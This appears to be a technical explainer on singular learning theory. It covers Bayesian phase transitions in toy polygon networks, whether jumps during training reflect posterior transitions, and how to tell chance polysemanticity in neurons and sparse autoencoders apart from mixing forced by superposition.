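L is the lowest expected loss in the region, λ is the value for the solution that attains this loss, and c is the sum of the terms that change more slowly with n. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, so each parameter adds half of log n to the complexity term, and that term is the same for every region. In a singular model, λ can differ between solutions.

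### How the trade changes with the amount of data

The first term measures how badly a region fits the data, and the second measures how precisely the parameters have to be set to achieve that fit. The first grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only with the logarithm of n. A difference in the second term can therefore outweigh a difference in the first when n is small, but as n grows, the posterior eventually prefers the region with lower loss, however small the difference.

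Take region A, with a higher loss and a lower λ, and region B, with a lower loss and a higher λ. If we ignore the constants, their free energies are equal when

n / log n = (λ_B − λ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

Above this sample size, the posterior favours B. This switch is a Bayesian phase transition. Researchers call the general principle internal model selection, because the posterior selects between regions of one model as a statistician might select between different models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) contrasts it with a regular model, whose posterior settles into a normal distribution as data accumulate.

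A region can have a lower loss and a higher λ than another and still never be the one the posterior prefers overall. For example, the 5⁺-gon, whose unused sixth feature has a positive bias, has a lower loss than the plain 5-gon. But according to the formula, the posterior would start to prefer it to the 5-gon only at about n = 1,600, long after it had come to prefer the 6-gon to both.

### The 5-gon and the 6-gon

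The network with six features and two hidden dimensions has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters. At the 6-gon, rotation accounts for one flat direction and the loss rises quadratically in the other 17, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

At the 5-gon, the unused sixth feature adds three more flat directions, one for its bias and two for the entries of its weight vector. That leaves 14 directions in which the loss rises, so λ is 7. This count is valid because, as Chen and colleagues proved, the loss near both polygons is a sum of squares in suitable coordinates.

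The 6-gon's loss is lower by 0.02055, so moving to it improves the fit term by 0.02055n and raises the complexity term by 1.5 log n. The two changes cancel when n/log n is about 73, which gives n = 445. Chen and colleagues predict a switch at n = 601 instead.

The difference comes from the constant c. Chen and his coauthors acknowledge that the constant terms are "not well-understood", and they assume that the prior makes the largest contribution. Their prior is a standard normal distribution for every weight and bias, so its density falls as exp(−½‖w‖²), and each polygon pays ½‖w‖² in free energy. The 6-gon has more arms, longer arms and larger biases, so it pays 6.38, compared with 3.62 for the 5-gon. This adds 2.75 to the cost of moving to the 6-gon:

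| Samples n | Gain in fit | Extra complexity | Extra complexity plus prior term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.06 | 6.91 | 9.66 |
| 445 | 9.14 | 9.15 | 11.90 |
| 601 | 12.35 | 9.60 | 12.35 |
| 1,000 | 20.55 | 10.36 | 13.12 |

The formula also implies that the "jump" should be spread over a few hundred samples. If only these two polygons are compared, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the 5-gon at n = 470 and 10 to 1 in favour of the 6-gon at n = 730. Without the complexity term, the prior alone would favour the 5-gon only until n = 134.

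### A missing factor of one half

Chen and colleagues define the probability of a sample x as proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), where x′ is the network's output. The negative logarithm of this expression is half the squared error, but their calculation uses the full squared error. Including the one half reduces the gain in fit to 0.01027n and moves the predicted switch from n = 445 to about 1,010 without the prior term, and from n = 601 to about 1,317 with it.

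The paper's description of the sampling experiment uses the same definition. If the sampler used it as written, the prediction to test was 1,317, not 601. If the sampler used the full squared error, 601 was the right prediction and the stated probability model contains a mistake. The paper doesn't reconcile the two.

### Sampling the posterior

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled parameter settings from the posterior at a range of sample sizes. They used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which moves through parameter space and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size n, they generated 10 datasets. On each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each chain, ran another 5,000, and kept every tenth, which gave 3,000 settings per dataset.

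They sorted these settings by the number of corners of the figure enclosing the six feature directions and by the number of positive biases. For example, a setting with five corners and no positive biases counts as a 5-gon. A setting can have five corners without being close to the regular pentagon, so they also grouped similar settings on a two-dimensional map, ignoring rotations and feature order, and looked at examples from each group.

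The 5-gon was the most common arrangement until the 6-gon overtook it between n = 600 and n = 700. At n = 1,000 the 6-gon dominated, followed by the 5-gon and then a few 5⁺-gons. Some of the 5-gons had a short sixth arm that had no effect, and the freedom to vary that arm lowers the 5-gon's λ.

Two smaller networks also behaved as predicted. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominated the posterior at every n. With five features, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon as n grew. The 4⁺-gon never dominated, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's.

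### How close the agreement really is

The measured switch between 600 and 700 samples is weaker evidence for the predicted 601 than it appears. Near the switch, changing the constant by 1 moves the prediction by about 55 samples, and the prior term isn't the only constant of that size. Rough calculations from the published loss formula suggest at least three others, though these calculations aren't in the paper.

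The 5-gon's sixth direction and bias can vary freely only within limits. Once that direction extends more than about 0.24 toward one of the five arms, its feature starts to leak into another output. The prior puts only about 3% of its probability on directions short enough to avoid this, and the bias must also be sufficiently negative. Together, these restrictions add about 4 to the 5-gon's free energy in the limit of large n. At a few hundred samples, a little leakage barely affects the free energy, so the increase is probably closer to 3.

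The loss also rises at different rates around the two polygons, which affects how much volume each one keeps. This seems to favour the 6-gon by about another 3. Both corrections would make the switch happen earlier.

Random variation in the data has the opposite effect. The calculation uses the average loss over all possible inputs, but the posterior depends on the actual sample, and the most probable 5-gons leave out the feature that is weakest in that sample. With 600 samples, ignoring a feature adds about 33 to the total squared error on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Ignoring the weakest of six features typically adds about 5 less than the average, which favors the 5-gon and delays the switch.

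These corrections partly cancel, but each is at least about as large as the prior term, so the close match is at least partly luck. They also make it hard to tell from the experiment whether the factor of one half belongs in the calculation. With that factor, the constant would have to be about −3 instead of 2.75 for the switch to occur at 650, and corrections of this size could account for that difference.

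The evidence for the general mechanism is stronger. The 5-gon has a higher loss than the 6-gon, but it had more posterior probability at several hundred samples, and this advantage disappeared as n grew. The theory predicts this order, and it predicts the scale to within a factor of about two.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The formula is asymptotic, so the theory guarantees it only as n goes to infinity. Its accuracy at a few hundred samples has to be tested by experiment.

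Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into their plots below about n = 400. In that range, the posterior is so spread out that many settings aren't close to any known polygon, and the sorting procedure can put them in the wrong group. Variants of the 4-gon with dead features also start to take up a noticeable share, and the procedure has no separate category for them.

The sampler fails when n is large. At n = 4,000, the posterior is so concentrated around each arrangement that the chains hardly ever move between them, so the measured proportions mostly reflect where the chains started. In one example, most of the six chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left, and only one of these reached the 6-gon.

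The 4-gons also cause a mathematical difficulty. *Math for AI safety* notes that Watanabe's theorem requires the model to be analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. At a 4-gon, neighbouring arms are exactly perpendicular and their biases are exactly zero, so the smallest change can switch an output on or off. The loss still has a gradient there, but its curvature depends on the direction of approach.

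With four or five features, Chen and colleagues therefore list four possible values of λ for the 4-gon, from 4 to 5.5. For five features, with the prior term included, the predicted switch from the 4-gon to the 5-gon ranges from about n = 190 to n = 380 depending on which value is used. For six features, they have no theoretical value and use a numerical estimate of 5.3. The same estimation method gives 7.7 for the 5-gon, where the exact value is 7. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon does not have this problem, because the loss is analytic around both polygons.

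## Whether jumps in training reflect Bayesian transitions

A Bayesian transition is a shift in the posterior as the number of samples n grows, while a dynamical transition is a single network's move between critical points during training. Chen and colleagues count a dynamical transition when a run is near one critical point at some step, near another at a later step, and near no others in between. In their training runs, n stayed at 1,000, so the posterior given the training data did not change as the network moved.

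They still suggest that the two are linked. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that every dynamical transition in neural network training has a Bayesian antecedent, meaning a Bayesian transition between the same two regions in the same direction. The hypothesis doesn't include the converse. If two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier, the posterior may shift from one to the other even though no training run does.

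The hypothesis's definition of a "Bayesian transition" requires only that two regions swap places in the ranking by posterior probability at some sample size n. Neither has to be the most probable region. For example, one training run moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. By the free-energy formula, these two swap places at about n = 1,600, where both are less probable than the 6-gon. At n = 1,000, the size of the run's own dataset, the 5-gon is still about 30 times as probable as the 5⁺-gon by the same formula. The hypothesis therefore allows training to move to a region that is less probable given its own data, as long as the swap happens at some sample size.

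If we ignore the constant terms, a drop in loss has a Bayesian antecedent whenever λ rises. If λ falls along with the loss, the second region has the lower free energy at every n, so there is no Bayesian transition between the two regions. In practice, the hypothesis is close to the simpler claim that sudden drops in loss come with rises in λ.

### Evidence from the six-feature network

The polygons that hold most of the posterior's probability also account for the plateaus in training. Chen and colleagues argue that this overlap is not a coincidence, because singular learning theory and dynamical systems theory both give a central role to the critical points of the loss. But the overlap is weak evidence that the transitions themselves are linked. The posterior and gradient descent use the same loss function, so we would expect them to share critical points even if their transitions between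 those points had unrelated causes.

The estimated λ also rose at every observed transition, so when the two are plotted together, the loss steps down as the estimate steps up.

Chen and colleagues then compared free-energy curves to check whether each type of transition in their training runs had a matching Bayesian transition. Six of the eight types did, and the other two were inconclusive. For the move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, λ rises by about 2 and the loss falls by 0.035, which puts the Bayesian transition at about n = 380, or 327 without the prior term. Both inconclusive types start from a 4-gon with three dead features, and their curves cross at such a small n that a slight change in λ or in the constants could remove the crossing.

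The results for the six that passed are less certain than they seem, because seven of the eight types involve a 4-gon, where the loss isn't analytic. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the formula for those seven, and λ has to be estimated numerically. The eighth type is the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. Sampling the posterior clearly confirmed only the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which no training run made. So no transition in this network has clear evidence of occurring both in the posterior and in training.

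### Estimating the coefficient along a training run

Chen and colleagues used a method that Lau and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. It starts from a copy of the current weights w_t and explores their surroundings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back toward w_t, and adds random noise to every weight. If the steps are small enough, the sampler eventually visits each setting w with probability proportional to

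exp(−nβL_n(w) − (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²)

Here β, often set to 1/log n, makes the sampler more tolerant of higher losses, and ρ is the strength of the pull toward w_t. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ (average L_n(w) over the visited settings − L_n(w_t))

In a more degenerate neighborhood, the sampler moves more easily without raising the loss, so the estimate is lower. A direction along which the loss rises as z² adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss and therefore ½ to λ̂, which is also what it contributes to λ.

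The pull toward w_t distorts these values. A direction along which the loss rises as ½hz² contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + ρ)

so it counts for less than half of its proper value when h is below ρ/(nβ). With the settings of Chen and colleagues, this cut-off is about 0.007. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used nβ = 30 and ρ = 200 for a small language model, which gives a cut-off of about 6.7. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used different values of ρ for different parts of the network, and its cut-offs range from about 0.007 to 0.06. Estimates from different studies are therefore not on a common scale, and comparisons only make sense when the settings stay fixed.

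Another problem is that λ is defined only at a local minimum, but researchers estimate it throughout training. If w_t isn't a minimum, the sampler can drift to parameters with a lower loss, and the estimate λ̂ can become negative, which is impossible for λ itself. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* and report stable estimates when the sampler is pulled strongly enough toward w_t.

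Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at highly degenerate 4-gons. They attribute these to the sampler's step size, which they could adjust for a known critical point but kept fixed during training because they couldn't predict where a run would go. They maintain that the estimates still put the critical points in the right order. The evidence from training depends only on that order, but the size of a jump that starts from a negative value means little.

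### Plateaus without a posterior

The main alternative is the saddle-to-saddle explanation, which explains the jumps using only the gradient. As a deep linear network moves from one saddle to the next, its loss falls and it becomes more complex, but the process involves no tradeoff between complexity and fit.

This explanation can also account for the rising coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) looked for saddle-to-saddle dynamics in deep linear networks using a modified estimator, which replaces the training targets with the network's current outputs. The loss at w_t is then zero, so the sampler can't reach a lower loss, even at a saddle.

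We can apply this to the linear tied autoencoder in which each feature has its own neuron with weight w. Before the network learns a feature, w and the output are close to 0. The loss measured against that output rises as w⁴, which contributes ¼ to the coefficient. Once w reaches 1, the loss rises quadratically around it, which contributes ½. With two features, the coefficient climbs from ½ to ¾ to 1 while the training loss drops twice. An equation with no noise, prior or posterior therefore produces the two staircases again.

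The order in which the network learns the features doesn't show whether jumps in training reflect Bayesian transitions either. Gradient descent takes twice as long to learn a feature that appears half as often, and the posterior needs twice as many samples. But the order in gradient descent also depends on the initial weights. If the common feature starts at w = 0.0001 and the rarer one at w = 0.1, the rarer feature reaches 90% of its true strength at t = 6.8, while the common one doesn't reach 10% until t = 8.1. The posterior doesn't depend on the initial weights, so it still learns the common feature from fewer samples. An experiment that reversed the training order this way would show that the posterior's order doesn't determine the order in training, but it wouldn't refute the antecedent hypothesis, which makes no prediction about order.

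The two explanations also apply most naturally to different kinds of plateau. The free-energy formula compares regions around local minima. The loss in a region around a saddle is lowest at the region's edge, so the formula doesn't apply there, and whether a Bayesian transition exists can depend on where we draw the boundary. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise, can leave a saddle, but leaving a local minimum takes noise or large steps. When training is noisy, the width of a region and of the ways out of it affects how long a network stays there, so a Bayesian account could help explain the plateau.

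The Bayesian account also offers a quantity that researchers can estimate even when a network is too large for them to list its saddles. If a network jumped between two local minima, with both the loss and λ falling and with constants too small to matter, that would contradict the account's antecedent hypothesis but be compatible with an explanation based on gradients and noise.

### Whether gradient descent samples from a posterior

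Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small random batch. If SGD sampled from the posterior, a link between jumps in training and Bayesian transitions would be easier to explain. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) found that SGD with a constant learning rate can approximate a posterior if researchers choose the learning rate, the batch size and any rescaling of the gradient for that purpose. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) noted that SGD would behave like a Langevin sampler if its gradient noise were equally strong in all directions and didn't change during training.

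The six-feature network badly violates the second condition. At the plain 5-gon, no training example changes the sixth feature's direction or bias, so the batch noise in those three parameters is exactly zero. A Langevin sampler would keep moving them at random. This difference may explain why the posterior can shift to the 6-gon while training stays at the 5-gon. Adding a little independent noise to every weight during training would test this. If runs then began to reach the 6-gon, the missing noise was probably what kept them at the 5-gon.

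*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) criticizes the sampling view more directly. In a model that the paper solves exactly, SGD ends up on a one-dimensional set of parameters, while the posterior gives some probability to every region. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is therefore infinite in both directions. This is a strong objection to using the endpoints of SGD as posterior samples. It is a weaker objection to the antecedent hypothesis, which only compares whole regions, because two distributions with infinite divergence can still give each region the same probability.

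Supporters of singular learning theory concede much of this. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which argues that the theory matters for AI alignment, accepts that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters most probable under the posterior. It still defends the theory as a useful guide to experiments. *Math for AI safety* says the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

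*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, tries to repair the connection by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material. It concludes that, with reasonable settings, SGD's local steady state, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior (one that gives the data more or less weight than usual), corrected for how accessible different parameters are. This result describes how a network spreads out within one neighbourhood late in training, whereas the antecedent hypothesis concerns jumps between neighbourhoods.

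*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that a Langevin sampler moving among solutions with zero loss drifts toward the more singular ones, and that the pull grows without limit near them. The paper leaves open whether ordinary SGD does the same.

### Later tests

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have tested the hypothesis directly by both sampling the posterior and training networks for the same pair of regions, but several have tested related predictions.

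*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) obtained the opposite result from Chen and colleagues in a toy model of the same size. The paper used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, to train a network with six features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. The loss dropped sharply at around step 250, and the estimated λ fell by a factor of 3.3 instead of rising. However, the "before" estimate comes from step 0, before any training, and not from a plateau. The drop therefore isn't a transition between two critical points, and the initial estimate may not reflect any solution's complexity. The result shows that the estimated λ doesn't always rise when the loss falls, but it isn't a clear counterexample to the hypothesis.

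Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long a transition takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where reaction rates depend exponentially on the height of an energy barrier. In 60 runs of a toy model of superposition, the fitted line sloped upward with one method of detecting transitions and downward with a simpler one. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive. The experiment also used the difference in free energy between the start and end of a transition instead of the height of the barrier between them.

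Hoogland and colleagues followed λ̂ through the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text, and the other, with about 50,000, learned linear regression from examples in its input. Most of the periods between plateaus in λ̂ coincided with recognisable changes. For example, the language model first learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, then learned common longer sequences, and finally formed a circuit for continuing repeated patterns.

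But λ̂ didn't always rise. In the language model it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the first half of that circuit was forming. In the regression model it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, although performance on typical inputs kept improving. A falling λ̂ combined with improving performance is hard to reconcile with the antecedent hypothesis. These changes were gradual, though, and nobody has shown that they connect two critical points. Hoogland and colleagues say that neither saddle-to-saddle dynamics nor the usual Bayesian account explains them.

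*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative test so far, because it varied the task and compared the outcome with the predicted trade-off between loss and complexity. Each input contained examples generated by a linear rule, and the training data used M different rules. A network could apply ridge regression, a general method that works for any rule, or specialise in the M training rules. Specialising always gives a lower training loss, but the advantage shrinks as M grows, while the specialised solution should become more complex. The trade-off therefore predicts that networks specialise straight away when M is small, start with ridge regression and specialise later when M is intermediate, and stay with ridge regression for a very long time when M is large.

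That is roughly what happened. With M between 16 and 128, networks approached ridge regression and then specialised, while with M of 362 or more they stayed near ridge regression. The estimated λ of the specialised solution also rose above that of ridge regression at about the value of M at which this detour first appeared. However, the estimate stopped rising once M exceeded 32, which Carroll and colleagues hadn't expected. They also measured λ only in fully trained networks and didn't sample a posterior.

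The networks that never moved from ridge regression to the specialised solution are a problem for the Bayesian account, because with enough data the posterior should prefer the specialised solution for any finite M. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, the network losing its ability to change, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and training as possible reasons, but they couldn't decide between them. The absence of a move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon raises the same question in a much smaller network.

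*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extended the theory to networks that learn from rewards. The extended theory predicts that λ rises whenever performance suddenly improves. In the paper's experiment, networks learned to guide a mouse to cheese on a grid. Across 25 runs, the average λ̂ was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Late in the third stage, λ̂ slowly fell while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The free-energy formula allows this because a lower λ at the same performance lowers the free energy.

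The prediction held, but this experiment can't show that the jumps are related to a posterior. It didn't sample one, and the linear autoencoder shows that gradient flow alone can make the coefficient rise. The paper leaves the relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

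## Telling chance mixing apart from mixing forced by lack of room

A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to both dogs and airplanes might call it an accident of training. This could mean that the network had room to keep the two features apart, or only that dogs could as easily have shared a neuron with something else. Chance may decide which features get mixed even when a network has too few neurons and has to mix some. A network with plenty of neurons may also mix the same two features in every run because of something in its training data. Most available tests address only one of the two meanings.

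### Widening the layer

If features share neurons only for lack of room, the sharing should end once m reaches F. Chance sharing should continue past that point and fall only as 1/m. In the tied autoencoder, each neuron can hold at most two features, one with each sign. If the network represents every feature and m lies between F/2 and F, at least F − m neurons must therefore hold two. Random placement gives about F²/(4m). For 256 features:

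| Neurons m | Fewest mixed neurons possible | Mixed neurons if features land at random |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 192 | 64 | 85 |
| 256 | 0 | 64 |
| 512 | 0 | 32 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 |

The published experiment started at 256 neurons, so it covered only widths at which no sharing was necessary.

The test is much harder to apply to a language model because nobody knows F. A wider layer may also represent rare features that a narrower one ignored, in which case mixing caused by lack of room would decline slowly too. A gradual decline therefore fits both explanations. An abrupt end to mixing would be more informative, since chance collisions can't produce one. The test also gives only a total for the whole layer, so it can't classify a particular neuron.

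The difference also matters for removing the mixing. *Incidental polysemanticity* says that superposition in a layer without a privileged basis can be remedied by adding neurons until there are as many neurons as features, which is demanding but feasible. Adding neurons is a much less realistic remedy for chance mixing, which persists until the number of neurons is close to the square of the number of features (F²).

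### Training again from a new seed

If chance determines which features share a neuron, a new seed should produce different pairs. With 256 features placed at random on 256 neurons, two runs would have only about 0.125 pairs in common on average. Even three shared pairs would be strong evidence that something other than the initial weights helps determine the pairs.

Pairs that change from seed to seed are less informative. Chance probably determined which features were paired, but the network may still have had too few neurons to give each feature its own. For example, Longon, Klindt and Khosla's narrow autoencoders had fewer neurons than features, yet they grouped their features differently from seed to seed.

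A more targeted version would rerun training with the same seed and change a single weight. Suppose the features for dogs and airplanes share a neuron in the tied autoencoder. If the airplane feature's initial weight on that neuron is set to exactly zero, it stays at zero in this model, so the feature can't use that neuron. If the airplane feature then ends up alone on another neuron and the loss is no higher, the original sharing was avoidable and depended on that one weight. But with 256 features and 256 neurons, about half of the free places are on neurons that already hold one feature. The airplane feature would often end up sharing a neuron with a different feature, so the experiment would need several reruns with different starting weights.

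### Removing the penalty or the noise

Lecomte and colleagues argue that regularization and noise cause incidental polysemanticity, but removing them to see whether the mixing disappears gives results that are hard to interpret. Without the L1 penalty, the tied autoencoder has no privileged basis, so counting its mixed neurons would mean little. The count still makes sense in networks with a hidden ReLU, but a weaker penalty can leave more mixing, as it did in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Removing dropout is also hard to interpret, since dropout can favour mixed neurons whatever the initial weights are.

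Removing the penalty after training would be more useful if features sometimes occur together. In the earlier calculation for a settled collision, the penalty alone created the barrier that kept the features together. Without the penalty, turning one feature by an angle θ toward a free neuron changes the loss by −2p² sin²θ, where p is the probability of each feature. The loss falls from the start, so any small disturbance would grow and separate the pair. If every neuron already held two features, turning one feature would create positive overlaps with others, which would raise the loss more than the separation lowered it, so the pair would stay together.

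This test would need a long training run, because the features separate at a rate of order p², while the network learns a feature at a rate of order p. At p = 0.01, separation takes on the order of 100 times as long as learning. The researcher would also have to measure the angle between the two directions, because without the penalty the directions need not end up on neuron axes.

### Splitting a mixed neuron

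*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes an intervention on one neuron at a time. The researcher duplicates a mixed neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal. The researcher then adds a little noise to the incoming weights and trains for a few more steps. The hope was that each copy would take over one feature, but the paper didn't test this.

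In the tied autoencoder, the incoming and outgoing weights are the same, so each copy has to keep 1/√2 of every weight. The L1 penalty should then restart the winner-take-all race, with each feature moving to the copy where the noise made its weight larger. The two features have opposite signs, so they don't interfere, and if they never occur together, they should settle on copies independently. Half the time they should end up on different copies. Otherwise, they collide again on one copy and the other copy becomes empty. Repeating the procedure would separate half of the remaining pairs each time.

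It would also take more than a few steps. With α = 0.05 and a difference of 0.01 between the copies, the race lasts about 65 units of training time, more than twice as long as in the three-neuron example.

Separating two features by duplicating their shared neuron wouldn't show that the original mixing was an accident. Duplication adds room, so features that shared the neuron for lack of room could separate too. A fair test would delete an unused neuron for every neuron it splits. If there are no unused neurons to delete, that suggests the layer is short of room, although a neuron can also be unused because its ReLU never switches on.

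For a whole layer, the best approach is probably to keep the width fixed, push the network toward less mixing, and check whether the loss rises. The networks that started with negative biases came close to passing this test, since they mixed less and had comparable loss. Lecomte and colleagues end by calling for measurements of this trade-off between performance and polysemanticity in networks trained for real tasks.

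### Counting recoverable features

Shi and colleagues argue that polysemantic responses alone don't reveal their cause. Showing that a layer with m dimensions holds more than m features requires showing that more than m features can be recovered. Mixed neurons fit a model of chance collisions as well as they fit toy models of superposition, so observing them doesn't favor either explanation. This corrects a common line of reasoning, found in a passage quoted in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which treats agreement with observed polysemanticity as the best validation of toy models of superposition.

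Shi and colleagues quantify the criterion with the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set of features that meets their definition of superposition (overlapping directions that one decoder can read back), divided by m. In the network with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 128 features share neurons in pairs, and the features with a neuron to themselves don't overlap with any other. The packing degree is therefore about 0.5, well below the more than 1 needed to meet the criterion.

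Their second measure, the superposition benefit, compares the code's reconstruction error with that of the best code without overlaps at the same width. If m is at least F, the best code without overlaps has no error, so the benefit can't be positive. A positive benefit would show that overlaps help the network, which would be a good reason to expect training to favour them.

These measures still don't explain every mixed neuron. Suppose 300 features fit on 256 neurons and a decoder recovers all of them. At least 44 neurons must hold two features, but random placement would give about 88. The count proves that the layer is in superposition, but if placement were random, about half of the mixed neurons would be unnecessary, and the count doesn't identify which ones.

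Applying the criterion to a real network also requires knowing the network's features. Researchers usually estimate them with sparse autoencoders, but a large dictionary isn't proof that the network has as many features as the dictionary has entries. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

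Shi and colleagues write in their survey that the work on incidental polysemanticity established the mechanism in stylized settings and observed it "in trained models". Those models are the tied autoencoders with 256 features in *Incidental polysemanticity*, so the sentence doesn't mean that anyone has observed the mechanism in a language model or an image classifier.

### Interference that carries over between language models

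The most direct challenge to the idea that features mix by chance comes from language models. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied the small models Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, using sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer. They measured the interference between two features as the cosine of the angle between their directions. To judge whether the features had related meanings, they had another model describe each one in words and compared the descriptions.

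Gong and colleagues found 459,229 pairs with unrelated descriptions and strong interference in both small models. They then used two language models to search for less obvious connections, and at least one model produced a plausible connection for only 27.7% of the pairs. They conclude that the overlaps follow stable patterns and that this challenges theories that polysemanticity is an incidental product of training.

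They also tested whether the patterns carry over to larger models. They took text that strongly activates the interfering features and placed it in front of a prompt. They then checked whether words of the target type, such as locations, rose into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. Some of the success rates were:

| Target | Model | Strongly interfering text | Weakly interfering text | Random text |
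|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Llama-3.1-70B | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Gemma-2-9B | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Science | Gemma-2-9B | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama-3.1-70B | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

Across these three targets and three larger models, strongly interfering text outperformed random text by 0.3 to 6 percentage points. These differences were small, though most were statistically significant. For numbers, weakly interfering text worked better than strongly interfering text in two of the three models. For several other types of feature, Gong and colleagues saw no clear transfer.

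A second method, adding vectors to the models' internal activations, succeeded more than 95% of the time for some types of feature. But in the small models, this method worked about equally well whether interference was strong or weak, so its success is weaker evidence for shared interference.

Even so, the shared pairs are hard to explain by chance at initialization, because the two small models started from unrelated random weights. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine below 0.05, while these pairs had cosines above 0.4. If the same features overlap this strongly in both models, something the models have in common must have caused the overlap.

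Training data is the obvious candidate. Both models learned from large collections of English text, and features that occur in similar contexts may get similar directions even if their descriptions look unrelated. Gong and colleagues give the possible example of Beethoven and expressions of suffering, which may appear together in text because of his deafness. They also compared strongly interfering pairs with weakly interfering pairs whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. A language model picked the strongly interfering pair as more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance. Some of the interference therefore seems to reflect relationships missing from the descriptions.

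Shared data could make the same pairs recur even if the networks had enough room to keep the features apart. If room was short, the data could also determine which features were mixed. The study is therefore evidence against chance for the recurring pairs, but it doesn't show that the networks had to mix them. It also doesn't rule out chance for pairs that appear in only one model. To separate the effects of data and initialization, one could train copies of a single architecture, varying the seed and the training text independently. Pairs that recur across seeds but disappear when the text changes would come from the data.

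Features in these models also don't seem to be assigned to neurons uniformly at random. Among neurons strongly connected to at least one feature group, more than a third were connected to only one or two groups, while some were connected to more than 500. Uniform random assignment would make these counts much more even.

### Words with several meanings

Some neurons that researchers count as polysemantic may be responding to a single word. A neuron that fires for both financial banks and river banks could be mixing two concepts, or it could be detecting the word "bank".

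In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa used 407 nouns and verbs to compare activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

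A standard measure flags some neurons as polysemantic. Among inputs containing words with several meanings, about 57% of the pairs that activated these neurons shared a word form. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the measure in GPT-2, they reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons. They call this a conservative lower bound, but about nine in ten flagged neurons still need another explanation.

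Mixing also appears in sparse autoencoders, where between 18% and 36% of the active features responded similarly to both meanings of a word. For GPT-2, the share was nearly the same in a dictionary with 128,000 features as in one with 32,000. If a shortage of room or random collisions caused this mixing, the larger dictionary should have less of it, so the mixing seems to have a third cause.

It is less clear that word form is always the cause. Ait Hou and Hwa count a neuron or feature as not distinguishing between two meanings if its average responses to them differ by less than half a standard deviation. Some meanings had only about five example sentences, too few to measure such a difference reliably. One of their main examples doesn't distinguish between meanings, but it responded to 232 different ambiguous words and fired on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be a detector for one word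 either.

### Mixing that sparse autoencoders add

Sparse autoencoders can also create mixed features of their own when concepts occur together, as Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*.

For example, suppose that an activation contains concept A, concept B or both, along perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the autoencoder can use only one dictionary entry at a time. With only separate entries for A and B, it makes a squared error of 1 whenever both are present. With a third entry, A + B, it can reconstruct every input exactly. The mixed entry appears because the autoencoder can't use the A and B entries together and the dictionary has room for a third. Widening the dictionary further creates no pressure to remove it.

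Mencattini and colleagues also trained a small sparse autoencoder that started out nearly monosemantic. During training its directions rotated into mixtures, and its error fell below what any monosemantic dictionary could achieve with as few active features. Chance overlap at initialization can't explain this mixing. But the dictionary had only three entries for four concepts, so the example can't separate the effect of co-occurrence from that of too few entries. The quantitative theory also assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that dictionary entries are simple sums of them.

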